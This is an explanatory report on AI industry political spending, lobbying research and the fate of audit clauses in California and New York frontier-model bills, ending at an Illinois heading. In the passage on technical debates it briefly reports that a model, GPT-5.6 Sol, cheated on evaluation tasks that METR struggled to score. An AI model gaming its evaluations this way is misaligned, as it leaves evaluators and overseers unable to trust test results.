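A super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals and companies and spend them on advertisements, mailings and text messages about a candidate, but it can't give the candidate money or plan its spending with the campaign. It must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission and report what it spends for or against each candidate, so the public learns more about this money than about lobbying. A non-profit linked to a super PAC usually doesn't have to name its donors.

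Two networks fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. Public First started some months later to counter it and wants stricter rules. Each has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites filings showing that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same amount in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report on the election results carried by NDTV Profit.

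Anthropic's part in Public First is less direct. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to a connected non-profit on condition that none of the money went on elections. Amodei's gift is less than 2% of what Public First says it spent, so most of its election money must have come from other donors. The condition on Anthropic's gift restricts less than it appears to, because paying for the non-profit's other work lets the non-profit spend more of its remaining money on elections.

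| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter rules |
| Known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending, in NDTV Profit | At least $54 million (Bloomberg's count) | Over $63 million (the group's own count) |
| Candidates elected to Congress, in NDTV Profit | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

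The two spending figures add up to $117 million. The writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, recorded only $79 million from all AI super PACs in House and Senate races, according to Stan. Some of the difference went to races outside Congress, including over $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. The rest may be overheads, or advertising that the networks did not have to report as spending on a candidate. Public First's total is the least certain of these numbers because it comes from the group itself. On the published figures, supporters of regulation spent at least as much as their opponents in this election, which is not what most people would expect from the lobbying totals.

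Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It ended the election with just over $20 million. It was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024 to punish its critics in Congress and reward its friends. If this strategy succeeds, a group may not need to spend much the next time, because legislators will avoid offending it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether.

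Critics had doubted early on that this would work. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, published in October 2025, argued that there was little evidence that Fairshake had changed any election results and that its reputation came mostly from marketing. Legislators who believe the marketing may act as the donors hope, but only until the group loses a few prominent races.

### Why win rates mislead

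Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of their 48 races (85%), and Public First's won 59% of theirs. These rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because many of the candidates would have won without it. If a network backed 48 candidates, of whom 40 had a 98% chance of winning before it spent anything and eight had a 40% chance, an average of about 42 would win even if its advertisements changed no votes.

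Public First's record is no easier to interpret. If each of its 17 races had been a coin toss, it would have won ten or more about 31% of the time.

In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fairshake's spokesman had advertised a success rate of about 92%. White calls Fairshake's approach a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC spreads small sums over safe races to reward loyalty and improve its average.

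Leading the Future likewise put money behind Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners for Senate seats in states that reliably elect Republicans, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested races in the general election.

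Spending in a safe seat can still affect who goes to Congress, because the dominant party's primary decides the winner, and a primary has fewer voters and less advertising from other sources. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois against several opponents to her left. The network's spending may contribute a lot to a win like that, even though the general election that follows looks easy in the statistics. A fair assessment of the networks would compare each candidate's chances before and after the money arrived, in both the primary and the general election.

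Even a candidate who wins with the network's help may not vote as it wishes. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". Super PACs can't make a contract with a candidate, so donors have to rely on gratitude and the threat of spending against the candidate in the next election.

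### The New York primary

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, came second to Micah Lasher. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, working from election records, puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

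Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but it is hard to say whether the spending caused his defeat. Nearly twice as much outside AI money supported Bores as opposed him, so he should have benefited if this sort of advertising were decisive. Attacks may work better than praise, or the two campaigns may have cancelled out and voters simply preferred Lasher. A single race is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

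The result also did little for Leading the Future's policy aims, at least directly. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, so the district would have elected a supporter of more regulation whichever of them won. The network could still gain if legislators elsewhere concluded that writing an AI law would draw millions of dollars in attack advertisements, though they might equally conclude that it would attract $15 million in support.

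The victory also hurt the network. OpenAI's employees objected strongly after the race, and Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the network in October. According to NDTV Profit, the fight also mobilised supporters of AI safety. Public First, meanwhile, had spent nearly a quarter of its stated budget on a candidate who lost the primary.

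### The South Carolina Senate race

In the general election, Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Stan reports that two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, while Bloomberg reports more than $4.1 million. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, WIRED reported that the network's Republican arm alone spent over $2 million. Graham received 46.5% of the vote and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat.

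On 16 September, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Senate candidates in several states, including Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota. All four usually elect Republicans, so the group probably didn't set out to take a risk in any of them. By November it had spent at least $4 million in South Carolina alone, which suggests that it was trying to rescue a favourite who was in danger of losing.

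Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline", and the AI money may have backfired. But Republicans did poorly in many places that night, and a general swing against the party would have hurt Graham with or without the AI industry's help. In the closest races, most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost, including some backed by Public First. Still, about $4 million could not save a Republican candidate in a Republican state, which will make the next threat from Leading the Future less frightening. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

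### What money buys

The largest study of lobbying in Washington found a similarly weak link between money and results. To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner, Berry, Hojnacki and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of 98 issues on which organisations had reported lobbying. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, followed each issue for four years, from the end of the Clinton presidency into that of George W. Bush, and compared each side's resources with the outcome.

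Policy did not change at all on about 60% of the issues. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. One reason is that rich and poor organisations often work on the same side, so a dispute seldom sets all the money against all the campaigners. Another is that a serious attempt to change a policy provokes the people who benefit from that policy to organise. Defending the existing policy was by far the best position.

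The study does not conclude that money is harmless. Existing policy is partly the product of earlier fights, which wealthy interests may have won. A company that already has the rules it wants can spend heavily and be satisfied when nothing changes.

Later researchers have found more influence. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes and concluded that business groups and affluent citizens had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. Other political scientists dispute how they separated the wishes of the rich from those of everyone else, since the two usually coincide. Gilens and Page also measured which groups favoured a policy, not how much those groups spent, so their result is compatible with spending having only a weak effect.

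Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found that lobbying had a very small effect on whether Congress enacted a policy, but that companies still earned an average return of over 130% on their lobbying spending. A small effect can be profitable when the stakes are large. If a rule would cost a company $2 billion, and $1 million of lobbying lowers the chance of the rule by only a tenth of a percentage point, the company saves $2 million on average, even though the lobbying almost never changes the outcome.

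Even effective lobbying could show little correlation between spending and winning, because companies tend to spend most when they are in danger of losing. The 2009 study also predates super PACs, so it can't show what they achieve.

Its finding about existing policy does bear on AI. No federal law requires outside testing of frontier models, and a bill that did would have to pass the House and the Senate and get past the president. If it had an independent 60% chance at each stage, its overall chance would be about 22%. Supporters who spent enough to make one stage certain would raise that to 36%, while opponents who cut the chance at one stage to 5% would lower it to below 2%. A dollar spent against mandatory testing in Congress therefore probably has more effect than a dollar spent for it by Anthropic or a safety group. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election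 that AI regulation could not pass "without 60 votes in the Senate".

The same arithmetic works against his own network's main goal, a national rulebook that overrides state laws, because that also requires a change in federal law. Transformer noted in 2025 that an earlier attempt to stop the states from regulating AI had failed to get even 50 votes in the Senate. In Illinois, yearly outside audits are due to start in 2028, so their opponents now have to pass a bill to stop them.

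## Expertise and the supply of information to lawmakers

A legislator who wants a law on testing AI models has to decide which abilities to test, how to test them and which results count as dangerous. Developers know more about all of this than anyone in government. They have the models before release, their own test results and many of the engineers who could explain those results. Officials can hire engineers if they have the money, though the federal testing centre has little. But they can't examine an unreleased model or an internal test result unless the developer allows it or a law requires it.

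Suppose a committee is considering a bill that gives outside testers 30 days with each new model, and a developer tells the committee's staff that ten days is plenty. The developer may well be right, but to check, the staff would need the company's testing records or advice from an evaluator who has done such work and is free to talk about it. Without either, the staff can't tell whether ten days is enough or just convenient for the developer, and that figure may go into the bill because nobody else offered one.

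Lawmakers can depend on companies for information without being captured by them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, since companies' technical knowledge helps officials write rules that work. It is harder to tell when that knowledge gives a company more influence than its arguments deserve.

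### Helping allies and burying opponents

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to buy votes or change minds. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as a matching grant. The lobbyist gives a chosen legislator policy information, political intelligence and labour, and the legislator uses them to pursue a goal they already share. In this theory, lobbyists try to change legislators' preferences only under fairly uncommon conditions.

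A senator who thinks mandatory testing is premature might have one technology aide, with 100 hours for an AI bill and 100 for a bill on rural broadband. If a trade association offers two hours of research and drafting for every hour the aide spends on an amendment to make the tests voluntary, the aide's 100 hours produce 300 hours of work. The aide may also move some time from broadband to the amendment, because each hour spent there produces more. The amendment is better drafted and ready sooner, although the senator's opinion hasn't changed and nobody has bought a vote. A colleague who wants mandatory tests gets only 100 hours of work from the same effort, unless a safety group or a company such as Anthropic offers similar help.

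Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011) quotes the journalist Matt Yglesias on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's view of this theory. Legislators arrive in Washington caring about several issues and end up spending more time on the ones that moneyed interests also support, because they can get help with those. Lessig considers this corrupting even though it involves no bribe.

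Lobbyists' help to legislators can continue after a law passes. Hall and Miler (2008) apply the theory to legislators who challenge the decisions of government agencies. Such challenges take a lot of effort and bring a legislator little reward, so lobbyists who dislike an agency's decision do some of the work. An agency that ignores the legislator then risks an embarrassing investigation. If a federal agency wrote a strict testing standard, a developer could fight it this way without appearing as the complainant.

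In 2010 the law professor Wendy Wagner described a different process, which she called information capture. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Companies with large budgets can gain an advantage by submitting huge amounts of technical material, even if all of it is accurate. Reading 5,000 pages at 20 pages an hour would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. A large company can assign several lawyers to the job, but a campaign group with one analyst may have to give up, and the agency then hears mostly from industry.

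If subsidies are the main route to influence, developers would probably help mostly friendly legislators, usually in private and in a form that busy staff can use. Giving every legislator access to independent experts would reduce the advantage this help provides. If the volume of information matters more, industry's technical material would probably dominate the public record, and page limits might do more good than extra experts. Neither theory directly covers a developer withholding a bad test result, which may matter most in a dispute about safety testing.

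### What policy experts reported

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people or groups from American civil society, and four experts in Europe. They showed the interviewees a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

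| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering debate towards particular problems, remedies or measurements | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
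| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage, for example through sponsored content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, came up in only one interview. That expert mentioned the many comments companies had sent to NIST about its guidelines on managing AI risks. The withholding of information came up in nine interviews. One expert pointed out that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and another said that companies pick examples of responsible use to make regulation look less necessary.

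The former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", and compared debating them to debating the military about its own statistics. METR's trouble with scoring the tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated shows why this tactic could work. A legislator drawn into debating how to score those tasks would be at a great disadvantage against the people who built the model, but who should choose the scoring rule is a political question that requires no engineering knowledge.

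These counts show how many interviewees thought a channel was important, and a channel that everyone mentions may still change few laws. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so no one from a developer could say, for instance, that a company had withheld details for security reasons. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most of those worries were that rules would be too weak, and only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors.

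In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked for similar methods in news coverage of major international AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns with techniques used by tobacco, drug and oil companies. The list is useful for knowing what to look for, but it can't show how often a method succeeds, and journalists are more likely to write about influence when it looks scandalous.

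### What companies put in writing

Public comments offer firmer evidence because anyone can read them. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared the changes commenters wanted with the changes agencies made between the proposed and final rules. Agencies appeared to move towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted.

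This comes much closer to measuring influence than an interview does, but an agency might agree with a business comment because the comment was right, because a lobbyist had made the same point in person, or because the agency had already changed its mind. The rules also did not concern frontier AI.

Other research on comments has produced mixed results. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, review early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and a recent study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. The binding text of the rule did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, and Love thinks they do this to protect themselves in court. An agency may therefore cite a company often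 when explaining a rule even if the company had very little influence on it.

Tran and colleagues then examined comments on AI directly, using 40 federal dockets (files for a proposed rule or a request for information) that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These dockets had attracted 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with mass-produced duplicates and unreadable files. That left 2,664 comments, including 709 from businesses, the largest group. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked the results against comments that people had labelled, and sorted 26,540 cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

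The table shows how many sources each group cited relative to business, for comments of equal length. The last column multiplies each ratio by four, the researchers' estimate of citations in a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
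| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses also relied heavily on websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations more than three times as often. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies comment informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, the figures for companies alone understate what industry supplies, though adding the associations would not put industry ahead of the universities.

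Companies did not stand out for citing their own work either. About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited something their own organisation had produced. More than half of these citations came from 38 commenters, of which 13 were civil society organisations and ten were businesses. Businesses cited their own organisation in about 16% of the research works they used, compared with 40% for universities. This contradicts the paper's discussion, which states that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses' self-citations were, however, more often to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review (64%, compared with 39% for universities).

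These results weaken the claim that AI companies capture agencies through public comments. The claim depends on companies supplying technical evidence that others can't match, but here they supplied less of it per page than the groups supposedly being shut out. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", since companies that tell officials to wait for better evidence might be expected to supply some.

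But the comparison holds length constant, and much of Wagner's concern was about length. In the researchers' model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a university's would therefore contain about as many citations, and one four times as long would contain more than twice as many. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments, such as reports, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Their finding that business comments cite less evidence for their length is compatible with some companies still submitting more material than anyone else.

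Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of information because they miss the kind of knowledge that developers have and universities lack. Suppose a developer writes that its unreleased model completed 12 of 20 simulated attacks. An agency might value that sentence more than 50 references to published papers, but the result is unpublished, so it would add nothing to the developer's count.

The business category is also broad, because the researchers classified organisations by their main economic activity. A bank or manufacturer commenting on AI could count as a business alongside OpenAI. The results are therefore weak evidence about frontier developers in particular, since there are only a handful of them. The table that breaks the evidence down by type lists 26 dockets, so some of the results may be based on fewer than 40 separate proceedings.

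Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used their citations or the content of many cited websites, which could be anything from a technical report to a company blog. They also couldn't measure any effect on regulators, since many dockets had not yet produced a rule. Their description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options is therefore generous, since a group can cite a hundred varied sources in support of a single policy.

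Even a perfect study of comments would not cover lobbying through more private channels. According to counts cited by Wei and colleagues, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023 and took part in 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year. These figures measure access, not what people said. Tran and colleagues believe that companies also have an enormous advantage in congressional testimony, and cite Leach (2026), who analysed the themes of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI oversight hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Hearings are public, though, and critics also speak at them. Helen Toner and William Saunders both used what they had learned inside OpenAI to argue against relying on companies' internal safeguards, but outsiders cannot draw on test results that a company never discloses.

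### Safety research as a reason to wait

Developers can also influence lawmakers with public information, by persuading them to draw a particular conclusion from it. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing what the law will be. Most lobbying aims to change the law, and Yew and Judge think safety techniques can have the same effect.

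AI developers describe their model evaluations as rigorous, because the promises in their safety frameworks are credible only if tests can detect when a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. When governments propose binding rules, the same companies stress that the science of testing is young. OpenAI told the American government in 2023 that the science was "nascent" and that officials should help it mature. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The research that follows makes the voluntary frameworks look more scientific and a law seem less urgent.

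A developer could answer that there is no contradiction, because a rough test may be good enough to help a company decide when to be careful but too unreliable to serve as a legal pass mark. Similarly, a parent can use a home thermometer to decide whether to call a doctor, but not to diagnose the illness. This is a fair argument against fixed pass marks, but it doesn't justify refusing outsiders access.

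The argument that it is too soon to require testing must stop applying at some point, but a company that never says what evidence would be enough can keep making it indefinitely. Anthropic stopped making it in June 2026, when it proposed compulsory testing. This is evidence that its 2024 position was not a permanent excuse, though legislators had by then heard for two years that it was too soon.

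Yew and Judge describe similar uses of open release and of alignment, the attempt to make a model behave as people intend. Google told the European Union in 2021 that open-source software was critical to AI innovation and should fall outside its AI law, and the final law exempted it, with some exceptions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, AI systems check the outputs of other AI systems against written principles. European Parliament documents described the method as ensuring that a model follows the rules, which a training method cannot guarantee. If officials believe that a model is already compliant because of how it was trained, they have less reason to require external checks.

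Yew and Judge offer a conceptual analysis. They don't measure how many officials these arguments persuaded or claim that the techniques fail to protect people. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* goes further. Its researchers, who are critical of the industry, cite the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and conclude that companies had convinced the government to let industry expertise lead AI regulation. But the government might have signed the same agreements without any persuasion, because it had no legal power to demand the models and could test them before release only through a voluntary agreement.

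Dickinson (2026), a law professor who opposes most technology-specific legislation, agrees with these critics that government lacks expertise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that agencies without expertise must turn to the companies they regulate, so firms like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. He recommends writing fewer technology-specific rules and relying on general laws about fraud, negligence and contracts.

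This would remove one target for lobbying, but the information problem would remain, because a court deciding whether a developer was negligent also needs the developer's test results. Unlike a legislator's aide, a court can order the company to hand them over, but usually only after someone has been hurt. That may be too late for harms as large as those testing is supposed to prevent. A narrow law giving outsiders access to test results would address Dickinson's worry about ignorant regulators better than no law would.

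### Staff who move between companies and government

A company can also learn how government works by hiring people who have worked there, as Anthropic did for its lobbying team. Wei and colleagues heard about a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide may have helped, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest backer and was an obvious guest anyway.

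Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister. In government he was known as a critic of the technology industry, but after helping to found the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the European Union's AI law. His case is more informative than the Microsoft case because his position appears to have changed along with his job. However, he may have come to believe that the rules would hurt a European company he wanted to succeed.

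Some congressional offices have technical advisers whose salaries are paid by outside organisations, including technology companies. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that advisers protect the companies that pay them, or that they recognise unworkable ideas. The arrangement is an unusually direct form of the legislative subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe, because outside money pays for the legislator's own staff.

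Supporters of AI safety have done the same. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, a hostile opinion piece from 2024, cites press reports about a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" in Washington. The reports described fellowships that placed advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, with money from a philanthropy funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The piece repeats the phrase "took over Washington", which seems inconsistent with Congress's failure to pass any law requiring outside tests. But the fellowships gave one side of the debate access to offices that had few other experts, so the reasons for being suspicious of company-funded advisers apply to these advisers too.

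Some experts' careers don't place them clearly on either side. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, left to found a safety non-profit, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the federal testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. Critics could call him an industry appointment or an activist, depending on whether they opposed the companies or regulation. He was also one of the few people who had done the work the centre needed. One of the experts interviewed compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible specialists were independent of the industry, and expected many officials to seek jobs in AI companies after leaving government.

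The experts disagreed about how much these moves have mattered so far. Two thought they were not yet a major problem, while others expected them to become one once regulations took effect, because the people who wrote the first rules would be valuable to the companies that had to follow them. Limits on taking industry jobs after public service could reduce the temptation, but they would also make government work less attractive to the engineers it most needs. The known cases show only who has moved. To find out whether the moves change policy, researchers would have to compare how offices with and without such advisers handled similar bills, or examine whether officials' decisions changed before they left for a company.

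## What became of audit requirements in four state bills

Between 2024 and 2026, legislators in California, New York and Illinois included mandatory outside audits in four bills on frontier models. Only the Illinois requirement became law. Each bill's published drafts show roughly when the requirement was changed or removed, but it is much harder to find out who asked for that.

### California's SB 1047

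Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version would have set up a state body to oversee the largest models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The version that reached the governor replaced that body with a nine-member board that would have approved some regulations.

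That final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. From 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check "compliance with the requirements of this section". The section required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. An auditor could hardly confirm that a developer had obeyed that ban without judging whether its tests were good enough.

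The state would have had a lot of control over these audits. A state agency would write the rules for auditors, and the attorney general could demand the full report and ask a court for an injunction. For a first violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. Audits would begin in January 2026, a year before the agency's deadline for issuing its rules.

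More than 150 companies, groups and individuals opposed the bill, outnumbering its supporters by over three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The Chamber of Progress said that the bill was "based on science fiction fantasies". *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that OpenAI told Governor Gavin Newsom to leave AI rules to the federal government and warned that businesses might flee the state. Although the opponents had organised well, a YouGov poll that September found that nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill.

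The industry was divided over SB 1047. Elon Musk endorsed the bill, calling it a "tough call". Anthropic negotiated for amendments that would spare a developer from punishment unless its model harmed the public, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Brice notes that Anthropic neither supported nor opposed the bill outright in the letter. The audit clause remained in the bill after these negotiations.

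The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). A copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Opposition had grown over the summer but was still far from a majority.

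Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, and he wanted rules aimed at risky uses of AI. Neither his objection nor the ones from OpenAI that Brice reports were about audits. Besides audits, the bill required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits from the state. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether Newsom would have accepted an audit requirement on its own.

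### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate frontier models, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that SB 53 dropped the liability for catastrophic harms and kept a milder audit requirement. From 2030, outside auditors would have checked whether large developers were keeping their own published safety promises. At the end of August 2025, about two weeks before the final vote, legislators removed this requirement. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Without audits, the state would mostly have to rely on whistleblowers and incident reports to learn that a company had broken its promises.

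The timing suggests that industry pressure contributed to the clause's removal, but the companies' known requests were about other things. On 11 August OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote to Newsom, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Other companies complained, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and conflicting state laws. An audit adds paperwork and exposes secrets to the auditor, so these complaints may have been partly about the clause. It is also possible that Wiener dropped the clause on his own initiative to avoid a second veto.

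The evidence of lobbying influence is stronger for a different California bill, from 2024, that would have fined social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. Technology trade groups and Meta lobbied against it, and by the time the Senate's appropriations committee passed it, amendments had lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger. Pluribus News found that the amendments "hewed closely to Meta's recommendations". No company's written request matches the amendment that removed the audits from SB 53 that closely.

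Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* attributes the lighter duties for smaller companies partly to the industry's wishes. The Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, still opposed the final version. Anthropic endorsed it days before it passed, but the audit clause had already been removed, so the endorsement is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would have accepted the audits. Newsom signed the bill at the end of September.

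### New York's RAISE Act

Drafts of the New York bill suggest that its audit requirement disappeared earlier than *Show Your Work* (2026) claims. That report, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state initially passed the requirement and then dropped it during months of negotiations in which industry had a heavy influence.

As introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* let developers black out sensitive parts of a "safety and security protocol or audit report". LegiPlex, a service that tracks bills, also listed annual independent audits in its summary of the bill. The version that passed in June 2025 defined the same redactions without mentioning an audit report. The law firm Willkie's summary of that version, *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), lists an annual review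 of the safety protocol but no audit. The reworded definition is only indirect evidence, but together these documents make it very likely that the audit requirement was removed before passage, and therefore before the governor began to negotiate.

Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the bill before the vote and reportedly called legislators, according to *RTFB*, an essay supporting the bill. The memo or the calls might have helped to remove the audits, but the firm was trying to defeat the whole bill and failed.

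The later negotiations removed the June version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a more powerful provision than an audit. The June version also set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amended text published by the New York State Senate, which takes effect in January 2027, omits the ban and caps the penalties at $1 million and $3 million.

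That text also requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a new model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to hire an auditor. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out that a developer complies just as fully with a careless evaluator as with a rigorous one.

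Even lawyers have confused the versions of New York's law. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say that it covers only models with more than $100 million in computing costs and defines a catastrophe as involving at least 100 victims. The enacted text sets no minimum cost and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 victims, as California and Illinois do.

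The act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called it a victory won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). As the sponsor, he had an interest in describing it that way. The companies failed to stop the law, but it ended up without an audit requirement or a ban on dangerous releases, and its penalties were a tenth as large as those in the earlier version. It also created an office in the state's financial regulator, funded by the developers, that may add reporting requirements later.

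### Illinois's SB 315

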